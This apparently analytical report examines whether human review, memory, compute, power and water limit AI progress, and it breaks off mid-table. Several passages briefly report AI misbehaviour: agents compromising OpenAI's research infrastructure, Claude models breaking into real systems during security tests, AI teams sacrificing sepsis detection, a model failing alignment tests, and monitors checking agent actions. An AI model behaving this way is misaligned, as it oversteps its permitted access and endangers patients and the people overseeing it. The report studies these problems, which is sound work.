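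People and AI seem to notice different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found that human reviewers wrote 80 percent of the comments on a paper's novelty and overall merit, while AI reviewers concentrated on technical details. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) found a similar division in three laboratory experiments. Agents found faults in code and logs, and the person checked whether results made physical sense. The agents also corrected the person, who once gave a value that was wrong by a factor of ten.

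### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Reviewers can also fail because nobody is responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping costs low, but it couldn't do both.

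Teams sacrificed far more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the two weakest.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one of the eight coders the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, raising the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. A written safety specification alone added 15 points, and the two together added 32. Only the combination worked reliably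 across models.

The main difference was that agents in ordinary teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients and fix it. Those three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage. They explained less in a second task, a news recommender, where the gap was only 3 to 17 points.

The safety lead replaced an ordinary coder, so the team didn't need an extra agent. But the experiment used only Anthropic's models. The two goals also conflicted by design, so the experiment measured the agents' priorities more than their ability to catch accidental mistakes.

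## Human review in workplace records

Trials measure only how well a person checks one item. Workplace records can show what an organization does when several times as many items arrive for review, although other things usually changed at the same time as the AI did.

### Code and bug reports

In open-source software, much of the extra checking seems to fall on the most experienced people. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied projects before and after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Less experienced contributors produced more code, but it needed more rework. Core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code, and their own coding fell by 19 percent. Early versions of Copilot mostly completed lines that a programmer had started, so agents that write whole changes may add more to reviewers' workload.

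DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, surveys thousands of people in the industry each year. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI use was associated with 3.1 percent faster code reviews but a 7.2 percent drop in stability, meaning that more releases failed or needed urgent fixes. DORA suspected that AI makes it easy to write large changes, which are harder to review. In 2025, unlike the year before, teams that used more AI delivered more software, but their releases were still less stable. These are correlations between survey answers, so they can't show that hurried review caused the failures.

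Open-source projects have the least spare time for review because volunteers do much of the checking. In mid-2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, estimated that about 5 percent of that year's security reports described a real vulnerability and about 20 percent were worthless AI text. Three or four people looked at each report, often for half an hour or longer. At three people and half an hour per report, the team spent about 30 hours reviewing reports for every real vulnerability, before starting to fix it. In January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive to send bad ones. Better AI should raise the share of reports that are real, but each real vulnerability also needs a fix.

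Other projects refuse AI-written code. Gentoo and NetBSD, which make operating systems, restricted it in 2024, and the emulator QEMU did so in 2025. Copyright was a major reason for these bans, so they are weaker evidence that reviewers are overloaded than curl's decision is.

### Papers waiting for peer review

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 9,467 papers in 2020, 15,671 in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025. The field was growing quickly before chatbots existed, so how much of the increase is due to AI writing tools is unknown. About 20,500 people reviewed for the 2025 conference, and at four reviews per paper, they had to write an average of about four reviews each.

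Conferences have coped partly by recruiting authors as reviewers, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers. This works less well if AI lets the same authors write twice as many papers. In 2025, NeurIPS warned that it could reject the papers of authors who neglected their own reviewing. That October, the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting survey and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review, because its moderators could not keep up with them.

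Some reviewers also cope by having AI write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that 21 percent of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference were entirely AI-generated. If that is roughly right, the number of reviews overstates how much human checking the papers received.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can do most of the line-by-line checking of a proof. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. That version took 11 days to write and included 29,500 intermediate theorems.

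Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that one researcher directed dozens of agents, which wrote 13 million lines of Lean. A person reading 500 lines an hour would need 26,000 hours to read them all, or about 13 years of full-time work. Nobody has to do this, because Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step.

In November 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. They finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the first. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the second team started with 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. It also received the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and a list containing the theorem and 59 milestones, so it didn't have to work out what to prove along the way.

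Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. If somebody stating Fermat's Last Theorem typed "n greater than 3" instead of "n greater than 2", Lean would accept a valid proof of a weaker theorem that leaves out cubes. A formula copied from a paper can also change meaning, because 2 minus 3 equals 0 in Lean's arithmetic for natural numbers. People also have to check that the proof doesn't assume something unproved.

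Checking the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes little time because it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A theorem about more abstract objects can depend on a long chain of definitions, and an expert has to read every definition that affects its meaning. A mistake in a milestone might waste the agents' time, but it couldn't make a false final theorem pass.

Proofs written in ordinary prose still need human review. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts that same day and fixed more later in the month. The proof checker Lean would have rejected the faulty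 step if somebody had formalized it.

A correct proof also doesn't show that the agents behaved safely while writing it. In the 1,000-agent run, one automated system checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and another reviewed the agents' actions afterward. Software did nearly all the checking in the job Martin describes, but the job needed three separate checkers, and only one offered a mathematical guarantee.

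### Agents at OpenAI

Most AI research has no equivalent of Lean. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. The Rundown AI gives an average of 5.7 per researcher for October. At the October rate, a researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking agents' work would have 84 minutes for each agent-workday. The real figure must be far lower because researchers have other work, though much of what agents produce is intermediate and may not need a separate check.

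The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed tasks that researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the improvement.

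Rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A simple model shows how this affects the value of a researcher's checking time. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the researcher spends c hours checking the result and redoes every failure. The expected time is c + (1 − p) × T, so delegation saves time only if

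c < p × T

For a task that takes three hours by hand, this gives:

| Kind of task | Success rate | Longest check that still saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking training runs | 79% | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| All two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Complex inference coding | 25% | 45 minutes |

The model assumes that the check always gives the right answer and that a failed attempt is worthless. The saving is smaller if researchers sometimes accept bad work, and larger if failed attempts contain useful code. The pattern is still informative, because the tasks agents fail most often leave the least time for checking.

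The records probably leave out the tasks that are hardest to check. For the September edition, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those are the kind of tasks that take longest to review. Even among the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that edition, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

Agents have also reduced some staff members' workload. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, although it also names computing as a limit. Staff complaints about "AI slop" and poor research judgment fit that expectation, but they don't show how much these problems delayed work.

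Review has not stopped research from speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This finding may not extend to research with vaguer goals, where results are harder to check.

### Safety evaluation and the timing of releases

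In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The release was delayed because the model failed the tests, not because there was a shortage of testing. More evaluators would have reached the same result, perhaps sooner.

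A security problem had already interrupted training that summer. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that training used. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It also restricted where the Astra model could run after preliminary evidence that the model had dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2 percent, while computing for other models rose 17.2 percent.

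The increase offset about 85 percent of the decline, which implies that Astra-class work had used roughly a quarter of the computing in question. Safety work therefore held back one group of models while most of the freed chips moved to others. A shortage of computing would instead have left every project competing for the same chips.

Outside evaluation has been slower than development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on July 15, but METR published it on November 5, almost four months later. Four days after that, Anthropic described its experiment with the newer Claude Fable 5.2. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

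In October, METR published a faster but more limited second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's own report. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but judged the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

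More evaluators would help with some of this, but even with unlimited time they would learn little from a saturated test, on which models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) warns that it is becoming harder to measure how well models can do AI research.

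Access to evidence can also limit human review. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes how Anthropic began in October to give a six-person METR team nearly the same internal access as its own risk staff. The company gave up any veto over the team's risk analysis but could still remove confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded but can't check much of its reasoning.

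Some reviews are too large for people to do in a practical amount of time. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, human review would have taken about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work for one person.

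The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. But an earlier AI search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident. Staff found that set while collecting records to share with METR for an outside review. Claude was also reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

A company can also change the rule that makes evaluation a limit. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's charge that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and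 mandatory safety rules. Mandatory rules would make evaluation a firmer limit, because a company under commercial pressure could not waive them.

### Finding flaws and installing patches

Getting a security fix installed often takes longer than writing it. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, an American defense research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them. But before installing a patch, a company may have to test it on its own systems and schedule downtime. A faulty update can do serious harm, as in July 2024, when one from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

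Organizations were behind on fixing security flaws before the latest AI tools appeared. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they had fully fixed only about 54 percent of known flaws in devices such as firewalls and remote-access gateways over the year, and that the median fix took 32 days. If AI doubled the number of known flaws and the same teams fixed as many as before, the share fixed would fall to about 27 percent.

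That calculation is probably too pessimistic for cloud services, whose operators can test and install updates automatically on thousands of machines. It is more realistic for hospitals and factories with old equipment that they can't easily switch off. Skipping the test would clear the backlog faster and reduce the risk from attackers, but it would increase the risk from faulty patches.

### Is checking the scarce input?

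*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a theory for these cases. Computing and accumulated knowledge make tasks cheaper to automate, but checking the results becomes more expensive because mistakes in long tasks take longer to appear and qualified experts become scarcer. Human checking becomes "a key constraint", but firms under pressure to automate still release work without checking it, and hidden risks build up.

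Suppose a law firm pays $100 for someone to draft a contract summary and $20 for a lawyer to spend ten minutes checking it. Checking is 17 percent of the total cost. If AI cuts the cost of drafting to $1, checking still costs $20 but becomes 95 percent of the total, so a manager looking for savings would start with checking.

The value of the check hasn't changed either. If 5 percent of drafts have a serious mistake and the lawyer catches every one, the $20 check is worthwhile whenever the average serious mistake costs more than $400. Cheap drafting makes the check look expensive by comparison, but it doesn't change that threshold. But if weak liability leaves clients with nine-tenths of the loss, the firm saves money by skipping the check unless the average serious mistake costs more than $4,000.

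This may explain why organizations have responded differently. Curl's maintainers have to deal with bad submissions themselves, so they reduced the number coming in. Conferences recruited more reviewers and threatened the negligent ones. AI companies have automated much of their checking, and they keep changing their products during outside reviews. The theory fits the companies better than it fits the volunteers, who gain little from accepting more code.

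Its weaker assumption is that verification keeps taking more effort. Lean greatly reduced the work of checking a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and in the trial on debt cases, quoted evidence made the students faster. The effort probably rises most for work whose mistakes take months to appear, such as strategic advice or a change to a large computer system. It may fall for work that software can test immediately.

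### What European law requires

The European Union's rules limit how much human review firms can drop, but they rarely require a person to approve each output. Under the AI Act of 2024, companies must design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to ignore, override or reverse an output. The Act also mentions the danger of automation bias.

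The EU AI Act's strictest rule on human review covers systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

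The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws, but the person can still demand that a human intervene when a company relies on a contract or consent.

A formal signature may not satisfy that rule. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender makes the final choice.

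## Scarcity in prices and rationing

When buyers compete for a scarce input, its price should rise relative to the prices of plentiful ones. In a free market, the price would settle near the input's shadow price, but few AI inputs trade in a free market. Memory makers sell under contracts that can limit prices for years, regulators control much of what electricity and water utilities charge, and AI companies often limit customers' usage instead of raising prices. Prices can therefore stay steady during a severe shortage, so unfilled orders and waiting times may be better evidence of scarcity.

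### Memory prices

Memory has the clearest price record. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimated that worldwide DRAM revenue reached almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369 percent in a year, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) reports that shipments, measured in bits, rose by only about 4 percent within the quarter. Some reports present the two growth figures as if they covered the same period.

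TrendForce put revenue growth for the quarter alone at 24.5 percent, so the average price rose about 20 percent. Counterpoint Research (2026) had projected that DRAM production would grow 24 percent in 2026. If shipments grew by that much, the average price almost quadrupled over the year. Prices rose fastest in the first quarter, when contract prices for ordinary DRAM went up 93 to 98 percent (Evertiq, *DRAM prices surge*, 2026).

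The price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is used in AI chips, rose less than the price of the ordinary DRAM used in PCs and servers. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, while ordinary DRAM revenue grew sixfold. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found that HBM was selling for about the same price per bit as ordinary DRAM. Since HBM takes about three times as many wafers to produce the same number of bits, a wafer of ordinary DRAM was bringing in roughly three times as much revenue as a wafer of HBM.

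The most likely explanation is that buyers had agreed on HBM prices before the surge. If so, HBM's price did not fully reflect its scarcity, though it has started to catch up. A Counterpoint analyst said in October that DRAM had reached about $2 per gigabit and HBM4 was heading toward $4. Even at $4, a wafer would bring in a third less revenue as HBM than as ordinary DRAM, unless HBM4 needs fewer wafers per bit than HBM3E did.

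AI is also raising demand for ordinary DRAM. Agents run much of their work on general-purpose processors (CPUs). Counterpoint found that AI systems now have one CPU for every two AI chips, up from one for every four. Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has up to 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, almost three times as much as in the previous generation.

DRAM price increases have slowed since the summer, but that is weak evidence that the shortage is easing. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of all purchases. TrendForce also thinks phone and PC makers are close to the most they can pay.

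Some buyers can't get all the memory they have contracted for. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, said in November that the company had contracts but couldn't get enough volume. It was paying 30 to 50 percent above contract prices on the spot market, where buyers purchase chips for immediate delivery (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports an industry forecast that supply from the leading makers will shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. This seems to conflict with TrendForce's forecast that total shipments will grow. Both could be right if the industry forecast describes the supply left for smaller buyers after the cloud companies take their share.

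### Phones and PCs that nobody will build

Phone and PC makers are being outcompeted for memory. The research firm IDC estimates that long-term agreements and AI orders take about half of the world's capacity for DRAM and flash storage (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). In December, IDC forecast that phone and PC shipments would fall for two years.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
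| Phones shipped | 1.09 billion (down 14%) | 953 million (down 12.6%) |
| PCs shipped | 255 million (down 13.9%) | 227 million (down 11.2%) |

IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, up 16.5 percent in a year (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive*).

Phones under $200 account for the whole forecast decline in phone shipments between 2025 and 2027. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) lists 533 million shipped in 2025 and a forecast of 180 million for 2027. This is a fall of 353 million, compared with a fall of about 315 million in total phone shipments. Shipments of more expensive phones therefore rise slightly, partly because some models that used to cost $180 will cost more than $200.

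The displaced buyers are also spending more on memory. The Korea Times (2026) reports a Counterpoint projection that memory revenue will grow 4.2 times in 2026 and that servers' share of it will rise from 37 to 56 percent. Other buyers' spending on memory would then almost triple, even as they ship fewer devices.

### Who expects relief, and when

Chen doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028, and SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. Chen's company and SK hynix both profit from high prices. In April, TechInsights (2026) projected that DRAM makers would earn $1.6 trillion in operating income on $2 trillion in revenue between 2026 and 2028, an 80% margin. A supplier that persuades customers to expect a long shortage can also get them to sign long contracts at today's prices.

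Analysts who don't sell memory give dates close to Chen's. IDC expects no relief for PC buyers until late 2028. In September, Counterpoint Research thought even a gradual price decline was unlikely for at least a year and a half, or until about March 2028. Late 2028 is therefore a reasonable estimate, while the 2030 date is based mostly on a claim by SK hynix.

### Computing: limits instead of higher prices

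In late March 2026, some subscribers to Anthropic's Claude used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made allowances run down faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week rose to four million.

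A $20 AI subscription would need a usage limit even if chips were plentiful. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies computing supply, told the magazine that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Peak-hour limits are better evidence of a shortage, because the same request uses more of a subscriber's allowance then than at quieter times. Heim thinks companies could raise prices but prefer limits so that everybody can keep using the product.

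AI companies also choose how much of their computing to give customers. Heim mentioned reports that about 60 percent of computing went to research and development. A company could quickly relax its usage limits by running fewer experiments, so those limits partly reflect how much it values its research.

Rental prices suggest that the chip shortage eased and then returned. Renting an H100 cost as much as $8 an hour in 2023 and often $2 to $3 by late 2024. Amazon's cloud business cut prices for several kinds of Nvidia chips by up to 45 percent in June 2025, then raised the price of reserving H200s by about 15 percent in January 2026. A chip usually gets cheaper to rent as faster ones arrive, so a price increase on an older model is a fairly strong sign of scarcity. But list prices leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

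Statements about lost sales need similar care. In January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said its cloud business would have grown by more than 40 percent, instead of 39, if it had received all the AI chips installed in the previous two quarters. Microsoft gave up those sales by choosing to use some of the chips for its own products and research.

### Do token counts measure demand?

Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that demand for AI was probably growing faster than the capacity to serve it. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View put the world total at around 5 billion. Both counts had grown about tenfold in a year, while Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold.

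Epoch AI also extrapolated from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 5 million output tokens from an expensive model or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million software engineers use AI daily. If they all used it this heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The newest Nvidia chips could supply only about 500 million a second for the longest requests.

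Epoch AI acknowledges that these figures don't measure how demand would grow if prices and models stayed the same. Google and Exponential View counted tokens that companies served, which can't exceed what the chips can produce. If tokens grew tenfold while capacity grew 3.4 times, companies must have used idle chips or cut the computing needed per token. If they used no idle chips, each token took about a third as much computing as a year earlier. Smaller models, shorter texts and better software could all have contributed to that drop.

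Falling prices also raise usage. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at between a quarter and a sixth of GPT-4's original price. Suppose prices fell to a third in a year and that tripled usage. Tenfold growth in usage would then have been only 3.3-fold at constant prices, about the same as the growth in capacity. Nobody has measured how strongly usage responds to price, so the true figure could be much higher or lower than 3.3.

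Traffic didn't suggest a shortage either. Five billion tokens a second is 3 to 8 percent of what Epoch AI estimated the newest Nvidia chips could process with Kimi K2.6, counting input and output. Larger commercial models, research and peaks in working hours explain part of the gap. The extrapolation from engineers probably overstates demand, because $300 is a spending cap and most programmers don't work for companies as rich as Apple. Peak-hour limits are stronger evidence of a shortage than the token counts.

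### Electricity: a capped price and an unpriced queue

The grid operator PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. The price for the year starting in June 2024 was $28.92 per megawatt per day. It rose to $269.92 for the next year, $329.17 for the year after that and $333.44 for the year starting in June 2027, which is more than 11 times the 2024 price. The last two prices were the highest the rules allowed. PJM calculated that the 2027 price would have been about $530 without the cap.

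That increase is steeper than memory's, but it matters much less to an AI company. At $333.44, capacity for a one-gigawatt site costs about $122 million a year, or 4 percent of the $3 billion in value that the site's chips might lose annually. Households and other businesses also pay the higher price, and it takes up a larger share of their budgets.

The auction price doesn't cover grid connections. Most operators assign those by queue, so there is no price to rise when they run short. A rough substitute is the amount companies spend to avoid the queue. At $2.5 billion per gigawatt, repaid over 20 years at 8 percent interest, an on-site gas plant costs about $255 million per gigawatt each year before fuel, about twice PJM's capped auction price. Companies that build one are probably willing to pay even more, because idle chips are expensive.

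### Water and review: shortages without a price

Utilities usually charge for water by the gallon, not for peak capacity, so water bills don't show when capacity is scarce. The earlier example site averages 0.2 million gallons a day and peaks at 1.2 million. At an assumed $5 per thousand gallons, it would pay $365,000 a year. Building 1.2 million gallons of daily capacity costs $12 million to $48 million. If the utility borrowed that amount at 5 percent, it would owe $0.6 million to $2.4 million a year in interest alone. Other customers cover the difference unless the utility charges separately for peak capacity.

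Raising the price per gallon would not fix this, because a site that uses water on only a few days would still pay little. A utility without spare capacity has to refuse new customers or make them wait, as the water authority in Newton County warned it might. These refusals are a better sign of the shortage than the utility's rates.

Human review often has no market. Volunteers check much open-source code and most conference papers, so they have no wage to rise when the work piles up. Inside companies, programmers and lawyers check AI output as part of a salaried job, and pay records don't separate that work from the rest. Firms that skip review don't bid up reviewers' wages either, even if their customers would be better off with more checking.

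The closest thing to a market price for human review is what companies pay experts to grade and correct AI output for training. Mercor, one of the largest of these companies, said in October 2025 that it paid an average of about $85 an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute check costs about $14. But these experts help improve future models rather than approve contracts or diagnoses for use, and a single average can't show whether reviewers are becoming scarcer.

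### Comparing cost with delay

A percentage price increase is a poor measure of how much a shortage matters, so it helps to compare each input's cost and the wait for more of it. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of $24 billion for a one-gigawatt site with 500,000 chips. The HBM figure assumes 288 gigabytes per chip at $2 per gigabit. The packaging figure multiplies chip designers' 2025 spending on packaging by the site's share of that year's packaging capacity.

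| Input | Cost | Compared with $24 billion | Possible wait for more supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $2.3 billion | 10% | 2–4 years |
| Advanced packaging | $0.5–0.7 billion | 2–3% | About 1 year, if the gap keeps closing at the 2026 rate |
| Gas plant on site | $2.5 billion | 10% | Over 6 years for a new turbine, by some 2025 estimates |
| Grid capacity in PJM | $0.12 billion a year | 0.5% a year | 7 years in Virginia, including construction |
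| Peak water capacity | $0.05–1 billion | Up to 4% | Up to 20 years for a new source |

The costs matter less than the waits. If HBM doubled to $4 per gigabit, the site would cost about 10 percent more, which a company that is turning customers away could probably absorb. Phone makers are less able to absorb higher memory prices. Memory was already over 10 percent of the component cost of Apple's iPhone 17 Pro Max in 2025, according to Counterpoint. If that share were exactly 10 percent and memory prices quadrupled, the total component cost would rise 30 percent. Buyers of cheap phones readily postpone purchases. This explains why AI companies keep getting memory while phone makers cut production.

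Some waits are also easier to avoid than others. A company can build in Texas instead of Virginia, or install dry cooling, but it buys memory from the same three main suppliers wherever it builds.

The table excludes human review because it isn't part of the cost of building a site. Review's share of the cost of a finished job can be far larger than any share in the table. In the law-firm example, cheap drafting raised it from 17 to 95 percent. The delay from review ranges from minutes for a contract to almost four months for METR's review of Anthropic's models.

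### Could over-ordering be creating the shortage?

Shortages give buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose ten companies each need 100 memory stacks and the makers can supply 800, which is 20 percent too few. If every company orders 200 in the hope of receiving 100, the makers receive orders for 2,000, or two and a half times their supply. If they build enough factories to fill those orders, half of the total capacity will be unnecessary.

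Forss (2026) argues in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment in AI infrastructure generally. The history of the memory chip industry gives this view some support. Demand can weaken before a new factory opens, and SemiAnalysis explains that manufacturers still need to run their factories near full capacity to recover their investment.

The last boom and bust followed this pattern. According to *Memory's $200B Inflection* (Bajarin, 2026), DRAM prices rose about 90 percent in 2017 and 2018, and yearly memory revenue had fallen to $85–90 billion by 2023. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* put memory inventories at 31 weeks in early 2023. They were back to normal in 2024, and by late 2025 the industry had a major shortage. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, told *Fortune* that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived.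 Shih expects new supply in late 2027 or 2028.

Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors were already asking in July whether the current expansion would also end in a glut. Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, over six months sooner than it had previously expected. If AI buyers use half of today's capacity and everyone else's use stays the same, AI buyers would have to double their use to absorb the increase. Sales of AI computing capacity have recently grown 2.5-fold a year, and if AI buyers' memory use grew as quickly, it would double in about a year. If AI demand stopped growing instead, a third of the enlarged capacity would have no buyers at current prices. Phone makers would buy some of it, but only at much lower prices.

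Inventories show little sign of a glut so far. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports that suppliers' stocks were at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026. But customers could be holding stockpiles, as Chinese companies did in late 2024, and these would appear in the figures only when the customers stopped ordering.

Long contracts may make the cycle less severe, because buyers can't cancel as easily as they could in 2018. But a contract protects a supplier only while the customer can pay. The Culled Criterion's *The AI Shortage That Could Become a Glut* argues that the shortage could end before the new factories open, if smaller cloud companies can no longer borrow to buy chips. It puts Nvidia's supply obligations at nearly $390 billion, but this figure needs a better source because the site uses AI to help write its articles.

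Over-ordering can inflate a supplier's order book, but Team Group's premiums and the falling output of phones in 2026 reflect chips that buyers wanted and didn't get. The orders for 2028 and later are much weaker evidence of real demand, because customers placed them during a shortage, when ordering too little looked riskier than ordering too much.

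## Forecasts compared with later results

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. The largest runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and developers were making them roughly four times larger each year. Six more years at that rate would bring the largest run to about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, or 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI calculated the largest run that each of four limits would allow, combined the results, and judged that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would probably be feasible. Later forecasts covered the whole industry and can now be checked against two years of chip sales.

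### Power and chips in the 2024 study

Epoch AI first estimated how much power the 2030 run would need. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 model with 4 × 10²⁵ calculations on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient and runs to last three times as long. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would also double efficiency. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

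To estimate the supply, Epoch AI started from 40 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States. At 15 percent growth a year, that would reach about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might hold a third of that and devote 80 percent of its share to one training run, which comes to 8 gigawatts.

The 30 gigawatts for AI is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in either one would change it substantially. Epoch AI assumed that other uses would grow 8 percent a year, though the forecasts it cited went up to 11 percent. At 11 percent, AI would get about 21 gigawatts and the largest training run would get 5.5, slightly less than that run needs.

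Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow 30 to 100 percent a year, in line with plans for packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and that each year's chips would be 44 percent faster. In the middle case, one company could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need only about 20 million.

| Limit | Largest run it allows (calculations) | Compared with 2 × 10²⁹ |
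|---|---|---|
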